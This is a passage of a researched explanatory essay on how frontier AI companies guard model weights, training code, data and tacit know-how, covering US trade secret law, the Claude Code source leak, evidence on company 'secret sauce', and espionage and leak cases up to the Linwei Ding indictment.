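# How frontier AI companies protect their know-how: secrecy, staff retention, employee monitoring and espionage

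## What do AI companies keep secret, and what does the law protect?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, train artificial intelligence models at or near the highest level of capability. To make a model, a company runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a network of numbers, and software adjusts those numbers little by little, for weeks or months, until the network predicts the data well. Further training turns the result into an assistant that answers questions or carries out tasks. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

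Rivals can buy the same chips and collect much of the same public text, so an AI company's lead depends a good deal on what it keeps secret. Some of that information is stored in files, and some is known by a few thousand staff who can change employer. US law protects the files more reliably than what staff remember.

### The kinds of secret

Of an AI company's secrets, a model's weights concentrate the most value in one file. Closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, has 176 billion weights, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a drive the size of a phone. A thief has to reach a machine that holds the file and copy all of it out without anyone noticing. Serving customers puts the weights on more machines.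 According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, companies train models on uniform, tightly controlled clusters but run the finished models on rented chips and in scattered data centres. A thief with the weights and enough hardware can use the model at once. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could also strip out the safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of anyone stealing a model's weights.

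Training code is far smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), estimates that a custom pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines. That is a few megabytes, small enough to email, and the many engineers who need the code keep copies on their laptops. A thief gets a working system, but one built around the owner's machines and internal tools.

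Training data takes up more storage than anything else an AI company holds. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of words), or about 60 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token. Much of the raw material is public, so a rival would most want to know which sources the company used, in what proportions, and how it filtered out low-quality text. Those instructions may fill a few pages, and a competent team can apply them to text it collects itself.

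Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or a model better and can be described briefly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call them "algorithmic insights" and sort them by the stage at which they apply. Some apply to training itself, such as a new network design. Others improve a model after its main training, or make the finished model faster or cheaper to run. These methods lack the slight natural protection that model weights get from their large size. Experts at the RAND workshop said that even the most valuable methods could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

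The value of a stolen method depends on what resources the thief has. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to train it further. Someone who stole that technique before it was published could have used it to improve every model they trained afterwards, if they had the chips, data and engineers to train models. The technique alone would not have given them a model to run. A thief without those resources could still sell the method to someone who had them.

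Product plans, such as launch dates, prices and unreleased features, are the least technical of these secrets. A single sentence can reveal them, and a rival can use them to time its own launch or undercut a price, but they lose most of their value once the product launches.

In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) gave a similar list of what intruders and insiders could take from American AI companies, consisting of models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets, and designs or other property related to AI hardware. The list does not include know-how, perhaps because it cannot be copied as a file.

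### Tacit knowledge

Know-how is the practical ability to build and train a model, including knowledge of what a team tried and abandoned. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which people can use but have not written down or cannot put into words.

For example, engineers on a long training run watch a number called the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. The loss should fall steadily, but sometimes it jumps. Someone must then decide, while the chips are costing money, whether to let the run continue, return to a saved copy of the weights or stop. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024), a chapter of a public handbook for engineers, compares the loss curve to a heartbeat, which one learns to read by looking at many of them. It distinguishes spikes that recover quickly, recover slowly or never fully recover. Its explanations of what causes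 them are "more often than not educated guesses". Inspecting the data that the model has just trained on seldom reveals the cause, because the trouble often begins many steps earlier and a single batch can be as long as a book.

Before training BLOOM, its engineers tried many times to train a model with 104 billion weights, but could not stop the loss from diverging early on. For the 176-billion version, they changed the number format the chips used for arithmetic, used much cleaner data and added a layer that keeps values in range. This time the loss spiked once and recovered in 200 steps. According to Bekman and Foreman's *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, Google's team saw dozens of spikes at irregular intervals while training its PaLM model. The team never found the root cause, and worked around the spikes by restarting from an earlier copy of the model and skipping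 the suspect data.

The loss rises when a model meets a batch of gibberish, but it also rises when the model develops a fundamental new ability. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* cautions that nobody can tell which has happened from the curve alone. Knowing when to leave a spike alone is therefore harder to write down than the BLOOM fix, which now takes up one sentence in a handbook. *Research on Loss Spikes*, a set of notes on the open model OLMo 2, records that larger models spiked more often, which no theory yet explains. If the same holds at the frontier, the people with the most practice at reading these curves work for the handful of companies that train the largest models.

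### Trade secrets in US law

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made stealing trade secrets a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 allowed owners to sue in federal court. The rules now sit together in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret, in any medium, if it passes a two-part test:

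- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret.
- The information has economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it, and cannot readily find it out by proper means.

What counts as reasonable depends on the case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), courts have looked for confidentiality agreements, need-to-know access, locked rooms and guards. In a case about Goodyear's tyre-making machines, an appeals court held that a jury could find it sufficient to have a fence, a checkpoint, confidentiality agreements and a ban on visitors' photographs. The court added that a company need not withhold information from its own employees about machines they need for their work. An AI company that restricts access to its code therefore protects the code and also strengthens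 its legal case.

Until 2016, the value test referred to what "the public" knew. Congress then replaced the public with people who could profit from the information, so a training trick that every large developer already uses is not a trade secret, even if hardly anyone else has heard of it. Owners also have to be specific. When xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to post summaries of their training data, the court accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, found that xAI had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'.

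Misappropriation is the legal term for wrongfully acquiring, disclosing or using a trade secret. Acquiring a secret is unlawful if the person knows, or has reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means. These include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking a duty of secrecy or inducing someone else to break it. Disclosing or using a secret without the owner's consent is unlawful if the person obtained it by such means, or had reason to know that it came from someone who did or that a duty of secrecy covered it. The same rule applies to someone who received a secret by accident and realises this before materially changing their position.

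An engineer who learns a training method at work has acquired it properly. Explaining it to a new employer in breach of a duty of secrecy counts as disclosure. If the new employer then builds the method into its own code, that counts as use, provided it has reason to know where the method came from.

Reverse engineering and independent discovery are both lawful, so two companies that discover the same method separately may both use it. Companies try to restrict reverse engineering by contract. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Camilla Hrdy, who notes that all ChatGPT users are subject to a clause against it.

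An owner who wins a civil suit can get a court order against further use, plus damages for its own losses and the other side's gains. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court may add up to twice the amount of those damages. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges under section 1832 of the U.S. Code for ordinary theft, such as theft for a rival, or under section 1831 for economic espionage.

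| | Theft of trade secrets (1832) | Economic espionage (1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, its agent, or an organisation it substantially controls |
| Injury to the owner | The thief must intend it or know of it | Prosecutors need not prove it |
| Link to a product or service in commerce | Necessary | Unnecessary |
| Longest prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
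| Largest fine for a person | $250,000, or twice the gain or loss | $5 million, or twice the gain or loss |
| Largest fine for an organisation | $5 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss | $10 million, three times the secret's value, or twice the gain or loss |

The maximum fine in each case is the highest of the alternatives, so a company that stole a method worth $100 million to it could face a fine of $300 million. The value of a secret includes the research costs that the thief avoided. To prove economic espionage under section 1831, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign state, or a body that the state owns, sponsors or dominates. They must show this even if an engineer takes the files to a private start-up abroad.

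### Where a secret ends and a skill begins

Hrdy (2019) explains in *The General Knowledge, Skill, and Experience Paradox* that courts in all fifty states let employees keep their general knowledge, skill and experience when they leave. The law encourages employers to share secrets with staff under reasonable precautions, yet a secret loses its protection once it becomes part of what those staff need to practise their profession. Hrdy finds that many courts don't consider whether this has happened. Instead, they ask whether outsiders knew the information, or whether the employee knew it before taking the job, and if not, they treat it as the employer's. They therefore overlook information that is secret to one company but still part of an employee's ordinary competence.

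Courts once refused to protect trade secrets that a former employee carried only in memory, but FindLaw's *The Cutting Edge of Trade Secret Law* describes memorised secrets as protectable, though hard to tell apart from the employee's skill. *Distinguishing Between an Employee's General Knowledge and Trade Secrets* (1994) called this distinction especially hard to draw for sophisticated employees in highly technical jobs. Under the federal statute, a court may not bar someone from taking a job, and any conditions it sets on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misappropriation, "not merely on the information the person knows".

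Training know-how includes both trade secrets and general skill. If a company had found the BLOOM fix and kept it secret, the particular combination of number format, data cleaning and extra layer would look like a trade secret, while an engineer's ability to spot trouble in a loss curve would look like skill. But the same engineer would also remember that the 104-billion-parameter run failed, and would avoid repeating it at any company, almost without thinking. Lawyers call this knowledge of what doesn't work negative know-how. *Spill Your Trade Secrets*, a 2017 article by the legal scholar Laura Pedraza-Fariña, argues that courts should leave technical negative know-how unprotected where a technology moves fast, knowledge is scattered among many firms, and a local community has a habit of sharing. Frontier AI meets the first two conditions, but its habit of sharing has weakened. The article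 is also only a proposal for how courts should read the law, so an engineer changing jobs cannot rely on it.

### Why secrecy and not patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, normally for twenty years from filing, in return for publishing how the invention works. Trade secrecy has no expiry date and may cost less. But competitors may reverse-engineer the secret or invent a way around it, as the legal scholar Nicholson Price writes in a passage that *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* cites.

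Companies have much stronger reasons to keep training methods secret than to patent them. A patent application commonly takes about two years, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some algorithmic advantages last only weeks. The law firm DLA Piper also describes patenting as too slow for meaningful protection. Enforcement would be even harder, because some training techniques leave no visible trace in the finished model. A company that patented one would have disclosed it to every rival and could seldom tell which of them were using it inside their own data centres.

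Copyright gives AI companies little protection. It covers code as a piece of writing, but Mondaq's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?* notes that it does not cover model architecture or training methods, and that registering a work puts at least part of it on public record. Secrecy has become the default for algorithms and source code partly because of these gaps, according to *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same work notes that outsiders cannot check whether an algorithm qualifies as a trade secret without seeing it. Showing it might destroy the secrecy, so most companies just assert that their algorithms qualify. Some of what they call trade secrets would probably fail the two-part test.

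### From open publication to withholding

AI companies used to publish more of their methods. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. That year, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind also described how to train a system on human preferences. As late as March 2022, OpenAI published a detailed paper on using human feedback to make a language model follow instructions. A year later it released GPT-4 with a technical report that left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the computing power, the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety.

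Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, list among their open questions how developers can secure algorithmic secrets and how the government could encourage this. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that users, insurers, investors and policymakers can still see little of how frontier systems are built, tested and safeguarded, though they accept that many of the details are legitimately confidential.

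DeepSeek is the main exception among the companies named above. It has published the weights of its V3 and R1 models, along with long technical reports on how it trained them. But the $5.6 million it gave as the cost of V3's final training run excludes all the earlier research and trial experiments, which its engineers used to work out what to put into that run.

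## Is know-how worth more than code?

DeepSeek's technical reports omit some of what its engineers learned from unpublished experiments. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given two rather different accounts of how much such know-how matters compared with secrets that can be stored in a file.

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI companies hold "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He said people were surely trying to steal these secrets and might be succeeding, and he asked the US government for help against industrial espionage, especially from China.

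In August 2025 John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, reminded Amodei of that remark on the podcast Cheeky Pint. Collison asked how an AI company keeps its lead when its staff take its secrets home every evening. Amodei answered that some secrets are still like that, but that as the field matures the advantage lies more in "know-how and ability to build complex objects". Other people soon discover a simple idea, such as a change to one element of the transformer. A system that is hard or just tedious to build gives a company a longer lead, because the knowledge belongs to a group and is harder to leak. He called this advantage "substantially more defensible", though he admitted that some of it leaks too.

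Both statements can be true if a secret is worth a great deal for a short time. If a company is about to spend $1 billion on a training run, a few lines of code that cut the necessary computing power by a tenth would save it $100 million. But Amodei also told the Council that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a trick that halves the cost puts a company about six months ahead of a rival that never learns it but otherwise keeps up with the field.

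Amodei's purposes also differed. An executive has reason to stress how easily the company's secrets could be stolen when seeking government protection, and how hard they are to copy when discussing whether the business can keep its lead. He gave no figures for either claim.

### How much do company secrets add to computing power?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They estimated each model's training compute (the amount of computation that went into it) as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Then they fitted this equation:

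ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

Here y is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and c is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as the score nears 100%. The term δ is the same for all models released in the same period, so it captures methods that spread through the whole field. The term ν is the same for all models from one company and represents that company's "secret sauce". The term ε is what remains for each individual model, and β₀ is a constant.

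The fitted value of β is 0.79, so ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. Dividing a company's effect, ν, by β converts it into a power of ten of compute. DeepSeek's ν is 0.28, which gives about 0.36, and 10 to the power of 0.36 is about 2.3. This is DeepSeek's compute efficiency factor, and it means that the small developers who serve as the baseline would need 2.3 times as much compute to reach the same score. Microsoft's factor is 60.5, and Nvidia's is the highest at about 61.

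The table applies the equation to a model that starts at 50%. The last column uses a lower slope of 0.47, which Mertens and colleagues found when they fitted the equation only to major developers' larger models.

| Source of the advantage | Equivalent increase in compute | New score, slope 0.79 | New score, slope 0.47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek over small developers | 2.3 times | 57% | 54% |
| Methods the whole field learned during the period | 7.5 times | 67% | 60% |
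| A company's efficient models over its inefficient ones | 41 times | 78% | 68% |
| Microsoft over small developers | 60.5 times | 80% | 70% |
| Growth in the top models' compute | 5,000 times | 95% | 85% |

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in performance, company effects for about 14% and shared progress for about 7%. The largest share, 47%, is not explained by any of these factors. The paper's summary gives the company share as 14–18%. That share reaches 34% in one of the samples limited to either the larger or the smaller models of ten major developers, where compute varies less.

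Compute matters much more at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a corrected score of 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 in the log-odds of the score. Extra compute would have added 2.9, shared methods 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. But GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B did for a Meta model, which subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier.

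Secret methods helped small, low-compute models more than larger ones. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell about fiftyfold over the period, and company-specific effects and shared progress contributed about equally to the drop. A company that steals another's methods might therefore gain more in efficiency than in peak ability.

The slope of 0.47 weakens the claim about the frontier. If that slope holds there, multiplying compute by 5,000 takes a model from 50% to 85%, not 95%. The time effect for those larger models also converts into an efficiency gain of about 51 times, compared with 7.5 times in the full sample. These figures are rough because the subsample has only 61 models, but the main estimate may well overstate the effect of compute at the frontier.

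The estimates are nearly useless for some of the companies with the most closely guarded secrets. The coefficients for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI convert into factors of roughly 9 to 13, but the errors are so wide that none of the three differs reliably from a small developer. These companies do not publish how many weights or tokens they use, so Mertens and colleagues took the figures from a website that estimates them. When they excluded those models, they still found that compute contributed most at the frontier.

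The company effect also measures more than know-how. The paper defines it to include good datasets, fine-tuning methods, engineering skill and teacher models, which are larger models whose outputs help to train smaller ones. The compute formula counts only the smaller model's own weights and tokens, so a company with a strong teacher looks more efficient than it is. A thief could copy the dataset or the teacher's outputs as files, but would have to hire the engineers or train new ones.

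Some know-how is probably in the leftover term. After adjusting for company and release period, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Part of that gap reflects models built for different purposes. But the analysis treats each company's effect as constant throughout the study, so the leftover term also includes gains from methods a company discovered partway through, along with luck.

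Some know-how must also be included in the compute term. A model appears in the data only if somebody finished training it and released it, so the data exclude the 104-billion-weight model that BLOOM's engineers could not stabilise and every other developer's failed runs. Training with 5,000 times more compute without the run collapsing takes know-how, but the regression attributes the result to compute.

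Amodei's account of progress has the same ambiguity. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he repeated his long-held view that clever techniques matter little compared with a few basic ingredients, such as raw compute and data. But his list also includes the quality of the data and the numerical stability of training, both of which take skill. He later said that someone who put $100 billion into a new AI company would also be betting that it could do everything else the existing companies had learned to do.

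The data end in March 2025, before most of the models now in use were released. They also exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because the amount of compute these models use while answering is unknown. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, progress at the frontier depended somewhat less on compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that results from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind such models, also improve steadily as training gets longer. That suggests compute still matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how far one company's methods are ahead of another's. A newer estimate would also lack published figures for the leading models.

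### What lasers and bombs suggest

Sociologists of science have studied people who had written instructions and still could not do the work. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) examined laboratories that were trying to copy a new gas laser, the TEA laser. None succeeded using only published or other written sources. Every scientist who got a laser to work had talked to someone who knew how to build one. Contact with a go-between who had never built a working laser was not enough.

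Physicists in Russia measured sapphire's quality factor, which describes how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Twenty years passed before anyone in the West repeated the result, and at least part of the delay was due to practical knowledge that the published figures left out.

By analogy, a spy who copies an AI company's internal reports but has never trained a model would be a poor teacher. An engineer who helped train the company's models would be a much better one, and a rival can simply offer that engineer a job.

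The analogy is weaker for code, because a program carries out the method that an article only describes. A laser builder had to guess at details the article omitted, while complete training code contains every instruction the machine followed. The code may still not explain why the engineers chose a particular setting, what they had already tried, or what to do when the loss jumps on a different set of chips. AI engineers can also test many of their guesses on small models with little compute. Collins's result therefore supports the view that a written description of a method is not enough, but it is weaker evidence about a full copy of the software.

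Nuclear weapons are a case closer in scale to frontier AI. MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) uses the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to building a bomb. If all the designers retired without training successors, the paper argues, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again could not simply copy the old ones and would have to rediscover part of how to make them.

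The two scholars gave the example of the Manhattan Project in The Independent. Its physicists expected to struggle to produce enough plutonium or enriched uranium, but thought that turning it into a bomb would be simple. Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

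But know-how was never the only obstacle to building a nuclear weapon. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis says a country needs nuclear material, processing plants, money and institutions that can manage a huge project, as well as scientists. The Soviet Union got a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs in 1945 and tested a close copy in 1949. In those four years it also had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium, so the delay doesn't measure how much the description left out. If a company stole a training method but had too few chips, it would be just as hard to tell how much of its delay came from missing know-how.

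A capable rival can also develop the know-how itself. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that DeepSeek was the first Chinese company to produce the same kind of engineering innovations as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. If so, lacking tacit knowledge delays a rival with good engineers and enough chips but does not stop it.

### What did rivals gain from Claude Code's source?

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code for the harness of Claude Code, its programming tool. The harness is the software that gives Claude Code's model its instructions and tools, feeds the results back to it and limits what it may do. VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026) reported that Anthropic released version 2.1.88 on 31 March with a 59.8-megabyte debugging file it had meant to keep internal. Outsiders used the file to find the harness's full source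 code, about 512,000 lines.

Developers copied the code across the internet within hours. Anthropic removed the package promptly, but by then people had made more than 40,000 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. An Anthropic spokesperson blamed a packaging mistake and said the leak had exposed no customer data or credentials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). The leak did not expose the model's weights either. The source code of an early version of Claude Code had leaked in much the same way in February 2025.

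Anthropic's leaked source code gave rivals a look at its plans. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the code contained dozens of switches for unreleased features that seemed finished. One let Claude review its last session and apply the lessons in later ones. Another kept it working in the background while the user was away. Axios also called the leak a "free engineering education" in how to build a tool like Claude Code, but noted that outside developers had already reverse-engineered it.

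Commentators disagreed about how much that education was worth. TechCentral.ie argued that the advantage increasingly lies in the workflow around a model, so a rival could copy the feel of the product without the weights. OpenAI had already chosen to publish parts of its comparable harness. eWeek's *Anthropic Leaks Claude Code, a Literal Blueprint for AI Coding Agents* (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI expected its advantage to come from other things, such as its model, development speed and distribution.

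Later tests mostly support OpenAI's bet. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models on 45 of the hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. They ran the models in three harnesses, which were Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program that gives the model a single tool. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 38 tasks in OpenCode, 37 in mini-SWE-agent, and 36 or 37 in Claude Code, depending on the run. A much smaller open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 10 or 11 in Claude Code. Changing the harness altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, about as many as rerunning the same harness did.

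OpenCode could have caught up by borrowing from the leaked code, since the test took place months later. But that wouldn't explain why mini-SWE-agent did as well as Claude Code with Opus 5.5. Its design is far smaller, with no long system prompt and no management of the model's memory.

Other comparisons have found larger effects. Zheng and colleagues (2026), whom Liu and Han cite, found a 27.4-point spread among five harnesses running the same model. But one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one, so part of the spread may come from how well each was connected. Liu and Han also found a few large gaps. OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with one DeepSeek model and lost by about 9 points with one Qwen model, on different sets of tasks. A harness that works well with one model can evidently work poorly with another, which limits what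 a rival gains by copying Anthropic's.

Benchmarks also fail to measure much of what the half-million lines of code are for. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding tools, including a circulated copy of the leaked Claude Code snapshot. They note that developers of commercial harnesses put much of their effort into preventing destructive actions, recovering from errors, controlling costs and making the tool pleasant to use. A rival might have learned a lot about these from the leak without improving its SWE-bench score.

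Barbaste and colleagues compared eight of the tools in April and again in July 2026, which happened to cover the months after the leak. In that time, OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's names for hooks, the points where a user's own script can run. OpenHands, an open-source tool, adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its way of dividing the instructions to the model so that the unchanging part can be reused at lower cost. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that a distinctive feature now loses its novelty within weeks.

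The timing doesn't prove that the leak caused the copying. Anthropic documents its hooks and plugin format for users, so rivals could copy both without seeing the source. Developers also borrow from tools whose code has always been public. In the source of one such tool, Hermes, its developers credit ideas to OpenCode, Codex and two others. The leak probably saved rivals some reverse engineering and showed them which features to expect, but I wouldn't value it much more highly on this evidence.

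The accident is also evidence about only one kind of code. The harness runs a finished model, so a rival who reads its code learns little about how Anthropic trained that model. Stolen training code, with the settings Anthropic used, could be worth far more.

### Can AI agents turn know-how into files?

The argument for know-how has so far assumed that it is in people's heads. AI agents, models that write code, run it and act on the results, may change that. An engineer who abandons an experiment may never write down why, but when an agent abandons one, the software that runs it can save the commands, the results and whatever the model wrote about them. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge, which covers anything that people can store, copy and transfer "by impersonal means". A saved session fits that definition, including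 its record of what failed, which lawyers call negative know-how.

Coding tools already store some of what agents learn. Nine of the eleven tools that Barbaste and colleagues studied can load "skills", which are folders of written instructions for a particular kind of task. Hermes can write its own skills from experience. Codex's agent can keep notes from one session to the next. Codex can also import a user's saved sessions from Claude Code, so records of an agent's work can already move between rival products.

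It is less certain whether the records are enough to pass on the skill. Lin and colleagues (2026), as described by Barbaste and colleagues, had an automated system improve a very simple harness based on its performance. The improved version solved 71.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When they tested the parts separately, long-term memory added 5.6 points, better tools 3.3 and other control software 2.2, while the rewritten instructions to the model lowered the score by 2.3. The improvements also helped models from other families, so in this case other systems could use files containing what one system had learned.

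Thangarajah and colleagues (2026), whom Liu and Han cite, found a limit to such transfer. Models trained further on records of work in one harness lost as much as 29 points when moved to a different one. Lessons learned from one company's tools may likewise work badly with another's. Both results come from software tasks, where a test shows within minutes whether the answer is right. The judgement needed for a frontier training run may be harder to record, because the consequences of a bad decision can take weeks to appear, and an agent may write down the wrong reason for a success.

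Know-how can also become a file if a model learns to run training experiments well, because its weights then contain that ability. Tacit knowledge, such as an engineer's judgement about a loss curve, is hard to copy between people because another person has to learn it. A model's skill may also be impossible to put into words, but anyone with the weights can run as many copies of the model as their hardware allows, without anyone having to learn the skill again.

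Amodei raised this possibility when Patel asked how AI companies would stay profitable. If models can produce other models, he said, that ability could spread through the economy until there was "no moat around anything at all". He expected this to happen only long after AI had reached the level he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre. Patel objected that AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which would then be abundant, and that its methods already spread unusually fast. Amodei replied that some parts of AI research were not moving as fast as coding.

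In the same interview he said that AI was already writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic, but he distinguished this from doing 90% of a software engineer's work. When a person decides what to try and an agent writes the code, the agent's logs record the code but perhaps only some of the person's decisions. As agents make more of those decisions, departing engineers will take less of the company's know-how with them. An intruder who copies the agents' logs could get the history of many projects at once, including experiments that no single employee knew about.

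## How do AI companies' secrets get out?

Most know-how leaves an AI company lawfully, when engineers take it with them to new jobs. Files more often get out because someone breaks a duty or the law, as when an employee uploads them, a supplier passes them on or an intruder copies them. A rival can also learn from a model's answers without obtaining the developer's files. Courts have examined only a few cases, mostly about chips and data centres. Much of the other evidence comes from companies and governments with their own reasons to complain.

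### Staff who move

Engineers who change jobs take tacit knowledge with them. This doesn't require theft, and nobody records what they pass on, so it may well be the largest channel for leaks and the hardest to measure.

The best-documented case led to a prosecution because the engineer took files as well as what he remembered. Anthony Levandowski worked on Google's self-driving cars before becoming an executive at Uber, which was developing its own. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*, he pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts of trade-secret theft. A judge sentenced him to 18 months and ordered him to pay a $95,000 fine and about $756,000 in restitution. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had gone to prison. The count he admitted concerned a weekly progress report that listed the project's technical problems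 and how the team had overcome earlier ones. Levandowski would have remembered some of that without the file, and it would have been much harder to prosecute him for taking only his memory of it to Uber.

### Conversation and publication

People can pass on a secret in conversation if it is short enough to say aloud, such as the idea behind a method or the news that it works. Companies also announce for themselves that a method works. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and more time to think, but withheld the training method. Every rival could still learn from the announcement which direction was worth funding. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

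A dispute in mathematics is about how much such a hint helps. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speeds. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Live Science reported the dispute that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"*.

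Buckmaster's complaint and OpenAI's denial could both be true, because the complaint is about what OpenAI heard and the denial is about what it saw. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, only one works, and each takes the same amount of work to try. Someone who tries them in random order needs 5.5 attempts on average, while someone who has heard which one works needs one. If all of OpenAI's agents ran throughout, its successful attempt took 880,000 agent-hours. If every attempt took that many, a reliable hint would save about four million agent-hours on average.

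Nobody has shown publicly that OpenAI received such a hint or acted on it. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds can arise with no outside force. The proof confirms that they had a productive line of work, but it doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI knew about it in the summer.

### Suppliers and contractors

Suppliers learn what a company is building because they have to make parts of it. The best-documented leak of this kind involves TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips. Chen Li-ming, a TSMC engineer, left to join the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which sells equipment to TSMC. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), prosecutors said he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information between late 2023 and early 2025. The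 colleagues photographed material about the etching equipment for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced.

Prosecutors said Chen wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and win more of TSMC's orders, not to help a rival chipmaker. TSMC spotted irregularities in an internal investigation and reported them in July 2025. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other TSMC employees to between two and six years. It also fined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.7 million). The court may suspend the fine if the company pays the same amount in compensation to TSMC and to the treasury. The ruling can be appealed. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that the technology had reached third parties.

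AI companies also send contractors instructions for writing and grading training examples, and these instructions reveal what the companies want their models to do better. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, had left confidential project documents for clients including Google, Meta and xAI open to anyone with the link. It's not known whether a competitor used them.

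### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

An insider can steal almost anything their job gives them access to. Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software that helps graphics chips run AI jobs efficiently. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded more than 1,000 by 2 May 2023.

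The files described the supercomputing data centres where Google trains and runs large models, rather than any model's weights. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, and of its systems for linking thousands of graphics chips, as well as a custom network card and the software that divides work among the chips.

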